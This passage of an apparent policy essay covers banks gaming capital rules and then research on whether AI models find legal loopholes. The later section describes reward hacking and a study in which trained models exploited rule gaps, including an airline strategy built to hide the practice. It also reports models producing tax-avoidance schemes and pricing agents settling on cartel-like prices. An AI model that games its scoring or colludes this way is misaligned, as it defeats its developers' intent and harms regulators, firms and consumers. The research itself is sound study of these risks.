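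The table uses risk weights from the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) for a 2.5-year corporate loan on which the bank would lose 45 percent if the borrower defaulted. Multiplying each weight by 8 percent gives the capital required for a $100 loan.

| Bank's estimate of default probability | Risk weight | Capital required on $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29.65% | $2.37 |
| 0.5% | 69.61% | $5.57 |
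| 1% | 92.32% | $7.39 |
| 2.5% | 122.16% | $9.77 |
| 3% | 128.44% | $10.28 |
| No estimate (fixed weight) | 100% | $8.00 |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's default probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent cuts its required capital by $1.82, or about a quarter, even though nothing about the borrower has changed. Lowering the estimate from 3 percent to 2.5 percent saves only 50 cents, because the formula is most sensitive to the estimate for the safest borrowers. Underestimates are also hardest to detect for these borrowers. Among 200 companies, a default probability of 1 percent means two defaults a year on average and 0.5 percent means one, a difference that could easily be chance.

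German supervisors approved each model separately, and a bank had to show that it had used the model in its own lending decisions for at least three years. It also had to check the model against actual defaults every year. But many banks had more than a hundred models with thousands of parameters, according to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015), which tested how accurate the models' estimates were.

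Their test used the slow approval process. Banks moved whole portfolios to the new approach in an order they had agreed with supervisors years ahead. For several years, a large bank therefore reported default estimates for all these loans, but the estimates set its capital for only some of them, and the rest still had the fixed weight. If the link to capital made no difference, both sets of estimates should have been about equally accurate.

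Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks had applied to use internal models, but they made about half of the loans. For their loans with fixed weights, these banks predicted an average default rate of 2.6 percent, and between 1.9 and 2.6 percent defaulted each year. For their loans under internal models, they predicted 1.8 percent, but between 2.1 and 3.0 percent defaulted. The predictions for this second group were too low in all five years, which included a recession and a recovery.

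Since the two groups contained different borrowers, Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed in the same year from two of these banks, only one of which had its capital affected by its estimate. A company's chance of defaulting is the same whichever bank estimates it. Depending on the comparison, estimates of that chance were 22 to 45 percent lower when they affected the bank's capital.

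The interest rates banks charged suggest that the low estimates were not honest mistakes. Rates averaged 8.9 percent on loans under the new approach and 7.7 percent on the rest, so banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer. But Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from loan balances and companies' total interest payments, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. A bank with few competitors might also charge more for a loan that really is safe.

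Comparing safe and risky borrowers gives a stronger test of whether banks chose low estimates to save capital. Under the formula, a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital for safe borrowers, so the errors should be largest there. Behn and colleagues found that, among borrowers with below-median default estimates, banks underestimated defaults by about 1 percentage point more when the estimate set their capital. They found no significant difference among riskier borrowers. Weak competition would not obviously produce that pattern.

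Banks with more control over the inputs also seem to have used that control to lower their measured risk. Loans under the advanced version had lower average risk weights than loans under the basic version in four of the five years, but higher losses in all five.

Risk weights averaged 49 percent on loans under the new approach and 61.6 percent on the others, though the banks lost about the same share of both. Banks that adopted the models also expanded their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that didn't. The published version, *The limits of model-based regulation* (*Journal of Finance*, 2022), concludes that banks with more to gain underreported risk more, and that sophisticated rules can backfire when strategic behaviour is hard to detect.

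This case falls between arbitrage and evasion. A bank breaks a rule if it reports a number it knows to be wrong, but not if it picks the most favourable of several defensible models, especially if a supervisor has approved that model. The German data can't show which of these the banks did, and a supervisor looking at a single model would also have struggled to tell.

### Estimates of trading losses

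Banks also estimate the risk of the securities they trade. Under rules the Basel Committee introduced in 1996, a bank could use its own model to estimate the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Its required capital was at least three times this estimate. The rules included a check based on how often the bank's losses exceeded the estimate. A year has about 250 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should have two or three of these larger losses, known as violations. From the fifth violation in a year, the multiplier rose in steps from three to a maximum of four.

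Underreporting could be profitable even after the penalty. Suppose the correct estimate is $10 million, so the bank needs $30 million of capital. If it reports $7 million instead, it initially needs only $21 million. With normally distributed daily results, it should have about 13 violations in a year, which raises the multiplier from three to four. The bank then needs $28 million, still less than the $30 million it would need if it reported correctly. The main deterrent was that a supervisor might order the bank to fix its model.

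*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks had substantially more violations in the quarter after their equity capital fell. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. An early draft of the paper (2014) found three times as many violations after a one-standard-deviation fall in equity.

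A weak bank in a turbulent market may suffer unexpected losses without having hidden anything, so violations alone don't prove underreporting. Begley and colleagues therefore also examined a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly, and banks' behaviour there supported a link between underreporting and saving capital. The World Economic Forum's summary for a general audience, *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), concluded that banks' own risk figures are least informative when supervisors need them most.

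### Shrinking for the reporting date

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee added a leverage ratio to its international rules, similar to the one the United States already had. Because the ratio ignores risk weights, a bank can't improve it with an optimistic model. But where supervisors measure the ratio on the last day of the quarter, a bank can improve it by shrinking its balance sheet for that day.

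The easiest assets to shed are those financed by repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank sells a security for cash and promises to buy it back, often a day or a week later. This is in effect a short loan with the security as collateral. The bank still counts the security among its assets and adds the cash, so its balance sheet grows, then shrinks when the repo ends.

A bank with $4 billion of core capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4 percent. If it lets $10 billion of repos run out two days before the quarter ends and replaces them afterwards, it reports a ratio of 4.44 percent. If supervisors instead averaged its assets over all 63 or so trading days in the quarter, this would raise the ratio only to 4.01 percent. To get the full benefit, the bank would have to stay smaller for the whole quarter, which would actually reduce its debt relative to its capital.

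Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, studied 36 large euro-area banks using records of individual repos from September 2016 to June 2021. The banks cut the repos on their balance sheets by about 12.5 percent (€66 billion) before the end of a quarter and by up to 25 percent (€132 billion) before the end of a year.

The timing of the cuts suggests that the reporting date caused them, rather than customers doing less business at those times. Banks began to cut two-week repos ten or eleven trading days before the date, one-week repos five or six days before, and overnight repos only in the last two days. In each case they started when a new repo would still have been open on the reporting date. Repo rates also fell, as one would expect if banks wanted to borrow less, whereas they should have risen if lenders had pulled back.

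The banks with the most to gain also made larger cuts. Banks with below-median leverage ratios cut their repos by €1.7 billion more per bank than the others at the end of a quarter, and by a further €2.3 billion at the end of a year. The year-end effect was especially large at the banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system, whose extra capital requirements depend on a score that uses year-end figures. A bank's risk-weighted capital ratio made no difference to the size of its cuts, which makes sense because cash has a risk weight of zero.

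Averaging appears to reduce the problem. The United States and Britain require daily averages for the leverage ratio, while France, Germany and Switzerland used period-end figures, according to American Banker's *Banks may be using Lehman-style trick to disguise their debt*. In a BIS analysis of dollar repos cited in the article, quarterly cycles were strongest among banks from countries with quarter-end reporting. The headline refers to Lehman Brothers' use of repos to disguise its borrowing before it failed in 2008.

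The Basel Committee objected to the practice in October 2018. It had seen more volatile markets at quarter-ends and described this as a sign of possible regulatory arbitrage, according to The DESK's *BIS targets liquidity cliff in repo*. That month, the ECB (2018) noted that several studies had already linked the leverage ratio to lower repo activity at year-end. The committee added disclosure requirements in 2019, including publication of quarterly averages. The consultancy Federal Financial Analytics (FedFin) said these would have been unnecessary if the 2018 statement had worked.

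Disclosure has not ended the practice in Europe. In data for 23 large banks from 2014 to 2023, the ECB found clear drops in repos at year-end, sometimes to more than 20 percent below the third-quarter level. Some of the decline is seasonal. But a bank that publishes an average still benefits from a low figure on the last day if supervisors use that figure.

### Staying below a size threshold

Many American banking rules apply only above a certain size, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added several such thresholds. Once a bank's assets pass $10 billion, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examines it, and the fees it charges shops for debit card payments are capped at about half the earlier average. Under the original act, a bank that stayed above the threshold for four consecutive quarters also had to run annual stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe recession.

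If banks avoid a threshold, more of them than usual should sit just below it, a pattern called bunching. *Fear of $10 Billion* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), by two New York Fed economists, looked for bunching among banks with $9 billion to $11 billion of assets. In the five years or so before the act, 48 percent of the quarterly observations were below $10 billion, compared with 77 percent in the five years after. There was no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion, so a general slowdown in bank growth is unlikely to explain the change.

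The share of banks near the line that crossed it and stayed above it for a year also fell, from about 15 percent to 7 percent. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, similarly found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their assets and loans more slowly. The New York Fed economists had also heard many anecdotes of banks waiting to cross the line until they could do so through a large merger. This would make sense, since a bank that reaches $10.1 billion takes on nearly all the new costs with hardly any new income to pay for them.

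Banks also kept their assets below regulatory thresholds before Dodd-Frank. The Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods, had more demanding compliance requirements for banks with at least $250 million of assets. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) describes significant bunching below that figure from 1996 to 2004 and none from 1986 to 1993, before the threshold existed.

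The evidence is weaker for larger banks. Dodd-Frank imposed many requirements at $50 billion, including stricter capital rules and plans for winding up the bank in a crisis. Liberty Street Economics found no systematic evidence of avoidance at $50 billion or $250 billion, because few banks were near either figure. In 2019 regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with four categories at higher sizes, so that requirements would increase more gradually. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring*, a later Cleveland Fed paper by Siedlarek and Wang covering 2016 to 2023, did find some evidence of avoidance. After the change, bunching below $50 billion declined, and banks began to bunch below $100 billion and $250 billion. With so few large banks, these results depend on the decisions of a few companies.

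A bank has to give up growth to stay below a size threshold, whereas it gives up almost nothing by lowering its default estimates. Economists can use the growth that banks forgo to estimate how burdensome a rule is. In *Watch What They Do*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) estimated the costs of Dodd-Frank from how many banks stayed just below its size thresholds. They found that the costs were substantial, but significantly lower than banks had said.

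A bank that stays small to avoid a rule may still serve the rule's purpose. If regulators worry that large banks endanger the financial system, a bank that stays smaller has reduced that danger. The New York Fed economists raised this possibility, citing former Fed governor Jeremy Stein's suggestion that capital requirements that rise with size work like a progressive tax on size. The argument doesn't apply well at $10 billion, since nobody considers a bank of that size a threat to the system. The rules there mostly protect consumers, who need that protection as much at a $9.9 billion bank as at a $10.1 billion one.

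### The Basel III repairs in 2026

The Basel Committee's main answer to low model estimates was the output floor, which it agreed in December 2017. A bank with approved models calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, using its models and using the standard weights. It must then use the larger of two figures:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model result) and (72.5% × standard result)

If the standard method requires $8 of capital for a portfolio, the models can reduce this to no less than $5.80. The floor applies to the bank as a whole, so a bank may still have very low weights on some loans if it has high weights on others.

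A bank gains from lower risk estimates only until it reaches the floor, which still leaves room for moderate underestimates. In the German study, the average risk weight on loans under the new approach was about 80 percent of the average on the other loans. A bank with that gap across its whole business would not have reached a 72.5 percent floor, though this comparison is rough because the standard weights have changed since.

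The EU has applied the floor since January 2025 under its third Capital Requirements Regulation. The floor started at 50 percent, rises to 55 percent in 2026, and reaches the full 72.5 percent in 2030, though some transitional relief lasts until 2032. At the 2026 rate, the floor for the portfolio above is $4.40.

The United States has no final rule yet. The largest American banks already calculate their capital ratios twice, once with their own models and once with the standard method, and must use the lower ratio, as Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame Take Two* explains. A low model estimate therefore can't bring their requirement below the standard one. In 2023 regulators proposed a new system that included the 72.5 percent floor, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). Regulators expected the proposal to raise the core capital requirements of the affected banking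 groups by 16 percent. Banks fought it, and a 2024 revision reduced the increase to 9 percent for the largest banks, but neither version became law.

Regulators issued a new proposal in March 2026. It would end the use of internal models for credit risk but keep them for trading risk, without the output floor that the international standard includes, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. It would reduce the largest banks' capital requirements by 2.4 percent overall, according to Roundtable Weekly's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1, 2026, that she expected the Fed to adopt the rules by the end of the year, as Schroeder reported in *Bowman* (2026).

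If the Fed does so, American banks will no longer be able to lower their credit risk weights by changing an estimate. But fixed weights would bring back the older incentive to keep the riskier loans in each category.

Supervisors can also use their own judgement to require more capital from a bank than the formulas do. In the United States, the Fed does this through stress tests that use its own models of a recession. Banks don't control these models, so they can't choose the inputs, and they can't easily adjust their business to models they haven't seen. Banks object that the resulting requirements are unpredictable and that nobody outside the Fed can check them.

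The Fed has moved towards the banks' position. In September 2026 it voted 6–1 to invite comments on its scenarios and models every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outsiders may catch errors in the models this way, but banks will also learn more easily which assets the test treats too leniently.

Regulators have also relaxed the American leverage ratio for the largest banks. Bowman said in October that banks were using the extra room to hold more US government debt (Campbell 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). That debt is very safe, so this use is fairly low-risk. But the leverage ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of which assets are safe.

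The Fed plans to raise its size thresholds so that tougher standards start at larger banks, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. It is also preparing a proposal to adjust its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. Bowman argues that inflation and economic growth push banks over old thresholds even if the banks have become no riskier, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Regular adjustment is a reasonable remedy for this form of threshold drift, but it will do little about bunching, since banks can stay below a moving threshold too.

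### How long the repairs took

The table compares these cases with the earlier ones. Each delay is counted from an early documented warning. Somebody may have noticed the problem sooner, so the true delays may be longer. For default estimates, the warning is a 2013 Basel Committee study, which found that banks' estimates varied widely even for the same loans.

| Technique | Early documented warning | Repair | Delay | What moved or stayed open |
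|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securitisation with recourse and remote origination | May 1994, US agencies' proposal | November 2001, US rule | 7.5 years | Short liquidity guarantees still needed no capital, and conduits grew |
| Conduits | End of 2001, Enron's failure | June 2009 accounting rule and January 2010 capital rule | About 8 years | Expected loss notes got around the first accounting fix |
| Low default estimates | 2013, Basel Committee study | Output floor, agreed in 2017 | 4 years to agreement, 12 to first use in the EU, 17 to full strength | Moderate underestimates stay above the floor |
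| Low estimates of trading losses | 2014, draft by Begley and colleagues | Output floor, agreed in 2017 | 3 years to agreement | The US proposal has no floor for trading risk |
| Shrinking at quarter-end | October 2018, Basel Committee statement | 2019, disclosure of averages | About 1 year, for a partial repair | Year-end drops continued in Europe |
| Staying below $50 billion | 2016, anecdotes reported by New York Fed economists | 2019, threshold replaced | 3 years | Bunching appeared below $100 billion and $250 billion |
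| Staying below $10 billion | 2016, New York Fed study | None by December 2026 | 10 years so far | Banks wait to cross through a merger |

Regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold mainly to ease the burden on mid-sized banks, so the short delay before they did is weak evidence of how quickly they respond to avoidance. The quarter-end fix was fast because it only required banks to disclose more. The fixes that required banks to hold more capital took at least seven years to come into force.

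The more durable fixes made it expensive for a bank to change the measurement without changing the risk. Daily averaging does this because a bank must stay smaller throughout the quarter to report a smaller size. The 2010 rule on conduits did it by removing the capital saving from using them. Fixes that only changed a number were less effective. The 10 percent conversion factor of 2004 left conduits profitable, and the new size thresholds gave banks new sizes at which to stop growing.

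A second measure helps if it has a different weakness from the first. A bank can lower its risk weights with an optimistic model and improve its leverage ratio by shrinking its balance sheet for a day, but neither tactic works on the other measure. This protection lasts only while both requirements are strict enough to constrain banks. American regulators have loosened the leverage ratio requirement and proposed lowering the largest banks' risk-based requirements.

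## Can AI models find loopholes in rules?

Bankers and their lawyers designed conduits and expected loss notes without AI. The work required people who knew both the rules and the business, and such people are expensive. If AI models can do this work, many more companies could afford it, and AI developers could do it with their own products.

*Human Indignity* (2018) predicted that a superintelligent AI running a corporation could act as a "super-lawyer" and find flaws in laws too long for any person to read. Researchers have since tested much more ordinary models. The test most relevant to regulation is in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), which starts from a well-known fault in how developers train models.

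### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a scoring system gives each of a model's answers a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so the model may learn to score well without doing what the developer intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for pleasing human raters may learn to flatter them, and one rewarded for passing an automatic check may learn to pass it without solving the problem.

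Liu and colleagues argue that regulations resemble reward functions because they set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and often leave their purpose partly unstated. A bank that replaced a safe loan with a risky one of the same risk weight under Basel I acted much like a model that exploits flaws in its scoring system. Liu and colleagues therefore asked whether a model trained to score well under a set of rules would find loopholes without being told to look for them.

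### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

To find out, Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated rule systems. The 32 historical ones come from real rules whose loopholes regulators, courts or companies later closed or tried to close. One covers the American insider trading rule that lets executives schedule share sales in advance. Another covers the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its legal liabilities into a new subsidiary that then files for bankruptcy. The researchers removed the later amendments, which they call patches, and kept them as an answer key.

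Another 20 systems are synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote them around planted loopholes, and people checked and refined them. The last 20 have the same underlying logic as the synthetic ones but fictional settings, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance.

They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. In each round, the model read the rules, its role and the scoring scheme, then wrote six strategies in plain English. The instructions did not mention loopholes. In the airline case, it played a traveller who earned a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving.

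Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as the simulator. It translated each strategy into a list of possible actions, worked out the consequences from a fixed description of how the system behaves, and added up the points. The trained model never saw the list of actions or the description. A strategy that violated a patch earned no reward. For the others:

reward = 1 if the strategy beat the best score so far, or 0.5 if not, + its rank within the group (from 0 to 1)

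After each round, Gemini wrote a patch for every successful exploit and added it to the rules, so the model had to find a different exploit. Ten rounds produced 60 strategies per case.

Gemini then compared these strategies with the answer key. Recall is the share of real patches whose loopholes the model found. Precision is the share of the model's strategies that matched a real patch.

### How many loopholes the models found

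The trained model reached 61.25 percent recall and 90.85 percent precision on the historical cases. Liu and colleagues compared it with three methods that used the same model without training it, each limited to 60 strategies. In repeated sampling, they asked the model again and again. In repeated prompting, they also showed it the growing list of patches. In evolutionary search, they had it combine and alter earlier strategies, and kept the best.

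| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Repeated sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Four other open models, trained the same way, found between 46 and 52 percent of the historical patches. One of them, with only about 4 billion parameters, found 51.88 percent, so this ability doesn't require a frontier model.

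The safeguards Liu and colleagues tried had little effect. Making the penalties in the scoring scheme 20 times larger delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed how many loopholes the model found, probably because a good loophole doesn't trigger the penalty. Larger fines would have the same weakness against a company that lawfully avoids an AI law. In three high-stakes cases, the most effective change to the training process reduced average recall only from 70 to 57 percent. When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative.

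Models often refused when told bluntly to hack the system, but almost never when asked to get a high score, although the resulting strategies exploited the same kinds of gap. A company looking for loopholes would presumably avoid the blunt wording, so refusals are unlikely to stop it.

### Drug patents and a hundred rounds of patches

Liu and colleagues also used the historical cases to compare the order of the model's discoveries with the order of real reforms. Their main example is the Hatch-Waxman Act, the American law on generic drugs. Under the act, a brand-name company that sues a generic competitor over a patent can delay approval of the competitor's drug by 30 months. Companies found ways to obtain several of these delays in a row, until Congress limited them in 2003 to one per generic application.

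The first patch from the model's run closed this loophole. The next ones restricted "pay-for-delay" deals, in which the brand-name company pays a competitor to stay out of the market. The Supreme Court made such deals subject to antitrust scrutiny in 2013. Later patches limited "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly altered drug before the old one faces competition. Bills in Congress would restrict this practice, but none had become law when the study appeared.

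The sequence is weak evidence that a model can predict reforms. Three items in random order would fall in this sequence one time in six, and Liu and colleagues describe the match as only a tendency. People had also debated all three practices publicly for years, so the model could have read about them.

Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 to 100 rounds in five historical cases, including this one, and new loopholes kept appearing. The model found 12 in the salary cap rules of the NBA, the American basketball league, and 65 in the airline ticket rules. Many of Gemini's patches prohibited the wording of an exploit or the way it earned points, and the model reworded the strategy while keeping the mechanism, similar to what banks did with expected loss notes.

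Repeated patching seems to have made the remaining loopholes less profitable, though it never eliminated them all. Scores peaked early in most cases, and in four of the five, no strategy passed the checks in the last round.

In the simulation, a patch took effect before the next round, whereas regulators took about eight years to fix the conduit problem. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this difference in speed its main concern, though its overall view is that legal tools can keep up.

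### Memory, simulation and the missing AI laws

Liu and colleagues took the historical loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, and the model had probably read many of the same texts in training. Some of its 61.25 percent may therefore come from memory.

The fictional cases are a partial check on this. No text about a real institution could have revealed their loopholes, yet the untrained model found 60.6 percent of them by repeated sampling. However, the cases came from a list of ten familiar kinds of loophole, so a model that knew the general patterns had an advantage. This limits the finding but doesn't invalidate it, because human advisers also work largely from known patterns.

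The results are less clear about what reinforcement learning adds. It raised recall on the historical cases by 7.5 percentage points over repeated sampling but did worse on the fictional cases. Individual runs also seem noisy, as recall in the insider trading case moved between 30 and 60 percent across settings with no clear pattern. A model trained only on the historical cases later beat models trained directly on the synthetic and fictional ones by more than 15 points, which supports training, but this comparison uses the model's best intermediate version.

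A company that wants a loophole can ask an AI model to find one, so whether training leads models to seek loopholes unasked matters much less for regulatory arbitrage than it does to AI safety researchers. The more relevant result is that a fairly small model with no special training found over half of the known loopholes in 60 attempts.

The measurements depend heavily on Gemini, which judged whether strategies matched patches. People checked 100 strategy-patch pairs and agreed with Gemini on 93. The task was hard for people too, since the two initial reviewers agreed with each other on only 83. A patch counted as found if one strategy matched it, so occasional false matches would raise recall for every method. Broad strategies also had an advantage. In the airline case, one strategy that combined several tricks in a single itinerary matched nine of the ten patches.

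Liu and colleagues also checked whether the model had merely learned which plans Gemini tends to score highly. When they showed it pairs of plans and asked which would score higher, it was right 53.7 percent of the time, little better than guessing. This suggests that it was exploiting the rules themselves.

No court or regulator has examined the strategies, and some may not be lawful arbitrage. The airline strategy used "hidden-city" tickets, where a traveller books a flight with a connection and gets off at the connecting airport because the longer trip is cheaper. It included advice not to link frequent flyer accounts to these bookings, so that the airline wouldn't notice the pattern. If the ticket contract forbids the practice, this is closer to evasion than to arbitrage.

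None of the historical cases that Liu and colleagues name is about AI regulation. But their list of loopholes for the synthetic cases includes staying just below a threshold, registering shell companies to qualify for a benefit, and interpreting a vague term in one's own favour. An AI developer could try each of these on a compute threshold, an entity definition or a reporting trigger. This is indirect evidence, though, and a model that finds an old gap in drug patent law might not find a usable one in SB 53.

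### Tax schemes written on request

Research on tax law comes closer to what a company would do, because the researchers asked openly for schemes. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, collected 36 schemes that American taxpayers had used, mostly from a public register kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS leaves out the details to avoid providing a manual. Reconstructing and checking each scheme took an expert at least nine hours.

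They then gave two models the relevant passages of law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a complete scheme. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview worked fully, as did 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. But the researchers had already done part of the work by selecting the relevant passages from a very large body of tax law.

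One scheme from o1-preview appears to be new, as Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier version. It uses a common trust fund, in which several parties invest together, and a straddle, a pair of financial bets in which one side gains what the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 percent of the fund, and the straddle produces a $100 loss and a $100 gain. The fund realises the loss first, and the taxpayer reports $90 of it. The other investors then put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 20 percent. Later in the same tax year the fund realises the gain, and the taxpayer reports only $20 of it, leaving a net loss of $70 to set against other income even though the straddle lost nothing overall. The other investors report the rest of the gain, so the scheme saves tax overall only if they pay a lower rate.

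The models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known schemes so that the scheme definitely wouldn't work, then asked newer models whether it might be legally viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken schemes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. An expert would have accepted none. A company using these models would have received many ideas but needed a lawyer to reject most of them.

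Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, relied less on the language model's judgement. They turned a small set of company and tax laws into code and used a language model to translate plain-English facts and new rules into the same code. A separate search program then tried different corporate structures for an imaginary American company with a valuable patent. The program could create subsidiaries in several countries, license the patent between them or transfer it. It then calculated the profit left after tax.

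After-tax profits dropped in sharp steps from one group of structures to the next, although structures with the same business in the same countries should have earned about the same if tax law were neutral. The most profitable group relied unusually often on two Dutch provisions. Further analysis recovered the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020. A company based in Ireland but managed from Bermuda licenses a patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the multinational's other companies.

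The researchers knew the answer in advance and chose the laws accordingly, so the program rediscovered a known scheme. Once the laws were in code, the program could compare thousands of structures, but language models were not reliable enough at writing that code. Fratrič and colleagues call this the main bottleneck.

### Planted flaws and unplanned collusion

Sadler and Sherburn (2025) found much lower scores in *Legal Zero-Days*. They asked lawyers to plant a serious flaw in real legislation while keeping the text plausible. In one case, the lawyer slightly changed some definitions so that conduct people would expect to be illegal fell outside the law. A gap in an AI law's definition of "frontier model" would be the same type of flaw. The best of six models from 2025 found the planted flaw in 10 percent of attempts, with a wide margin of error.

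Sadler and Sherburn's results differ less from Liu and colleagues' than they appear to. Sadler and Sherburn accepted only one correct answer and averaged over attempts, whereas Liu and colleagues gave credit if any of 60 strategies matched. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, 60 attempts would find it more than 99 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that misses a flaw once will often miss it again. But many attempts can still make up for a low success rate if someone can pick out the correct one.

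*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) found that when an instruction conflicted with a model's goal, the model could also exploit ambiguity in the instruction to serve that goal.

Liu and colleagues also cite *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) as work on loophole-finding, but its models had no statute to read. Two AI agents set prices in a simulated market, with instructions to maximise profit. When both aimed for long-term profit, they settled on prices about 22 percent above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10 percent when one agent aimed only for short-term profit, and to 7 percent when one had less data about its competitor. With five sellers, it was 3 percent.

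This matters for rules that target a specific act. Competition law is hard to apply to high prices when no one has agreed to fix them, and these agents reached the same result as a cartel without an explicit agreement. Nobody set out to avoid the law, so under the definitions used for AI rules, this would be a case of a rule that is too narrow rather than arbitrage.

### Use by tax advisers and tax authorities

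Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence of AI use comes from tax advice. McLaughlin (2026), in *AI in Tax Research*, reports that taxpayers, accountancy practices, companies' tax departments and law firms increasingly use AI for tax research, and urges extreme caution about errors. De Freitas, Randall and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence in tax*, expect AI to free up time for strategic advice and tax planning. Legitimate planning and aggressive avoidance use many of the same skills, but neither source describes an adviser using AI to invent an avoidance scheme.

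Britain's tax authority, HMRC, uses AI to enforce tax rules rather than find loopholes in them. Its chief digital officer said that AI helps protect and recover at least £8 billion a year, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Use Helps UK Tax Authority Recover About £8 Billion Annually* (2025). An HMRC official quoted in Think Digital Partners' *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (2026) gave a similar sum but for "the last couple of years", and credited older techniques such as machine learning, not generative AI.

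HMRC mainly uses AI to pick out risky tax returns and detect VAT fraud, according to Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration*. This helps against evasion, but finding gaps in the tax code itself is a different task. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 of their schemes with IRS researchers to help find such gaps, and regulators could use similar methods to test draft AI laws.

None of these sources documents a company using AI to avoid an AI law. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies rarely publish such plans, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that tax advisers guard theirs closely. For now, the argument that companies could use AI to find loopholes in AI laws rests on experiments and a comparison with tax.

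### Which costs of arbitrage fall

AI clearly makes it cheaper to search for loopholes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues report that many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, so the nine hours needed to reconstruct and check one known scheme would cost at least $9,000 at that rate. Sadler and Sherburn spent no more than $93 running each model through their whole test, including repeated attempts. Drafting is cheaper too, since a model can turn an idea into contracts or a compliance memo within minutes.

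This saving matters less for frontier AI laws than for tax. SB 53 is short, and its main definitions fit on a page or two. A company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also afford good lawyers to read them. Cheaper searches for loopholes help smaller developers more, and they help everyone more as the number of AI laws grows.

For large developers, the bigger gain probably comes from testing many arrangements at once. A model could compare combinations of training plans, subsidiaries and release dates under the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU, then repeat the comparison whenever a legislature amends one of them. Fratrič and colleagues' program did this for a handful of countries. AI may also reduce the engineering work needed to bring a training run below a threshold.

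Legal risk doesn't fall in the same way. Under American tax law, a taxpayer who discloses a scheme with a "reasonable basis" may escape penalties even if a court later rejects it. An AI developer that decided synthetic data didn't count towards its "original training run" would likewise be betting on how a court would read SB 53, even if a model helped write its argument.

A company also cannot shift the responsibility to the model. Tax Adviser's *AI in tax* says that British professional guidance makes advisers responsible for their tax advice whatever tools they use. In the 2026 case *Elden v HMRC*, a party submitted inaccurate extracts from real court decisions, and the judge warned that anyone relying on such references must check them, according to the accountancy firm UHY. HMRC's guidance for software makers, described in Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on AI Use in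 Tax Software* (2026), similarly says that generative AI should support human judgement, not replace it.

People still have to approve the plan, and any of them may object or disclose it. A conduit needed a bank's managers, auditors, a rating agency and investors. An AI developer would need its executives and lawyers, and probably the engineers who plan its training runs. If the arrangement became public, customers and legislators might react badly even if it was lawful, and making loopholes easier to find does not reduce that risk.

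Using AI to find loopholes may also add a risk, because a company that asks a model how to keep a training run below 10^26 operations creates a written record of its motive. That record may not have the legal protection of a conversation with a lawyer, and it would help investigators tell arbitrage from drift.

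## Can developers build frontier models below the compute thresholds?

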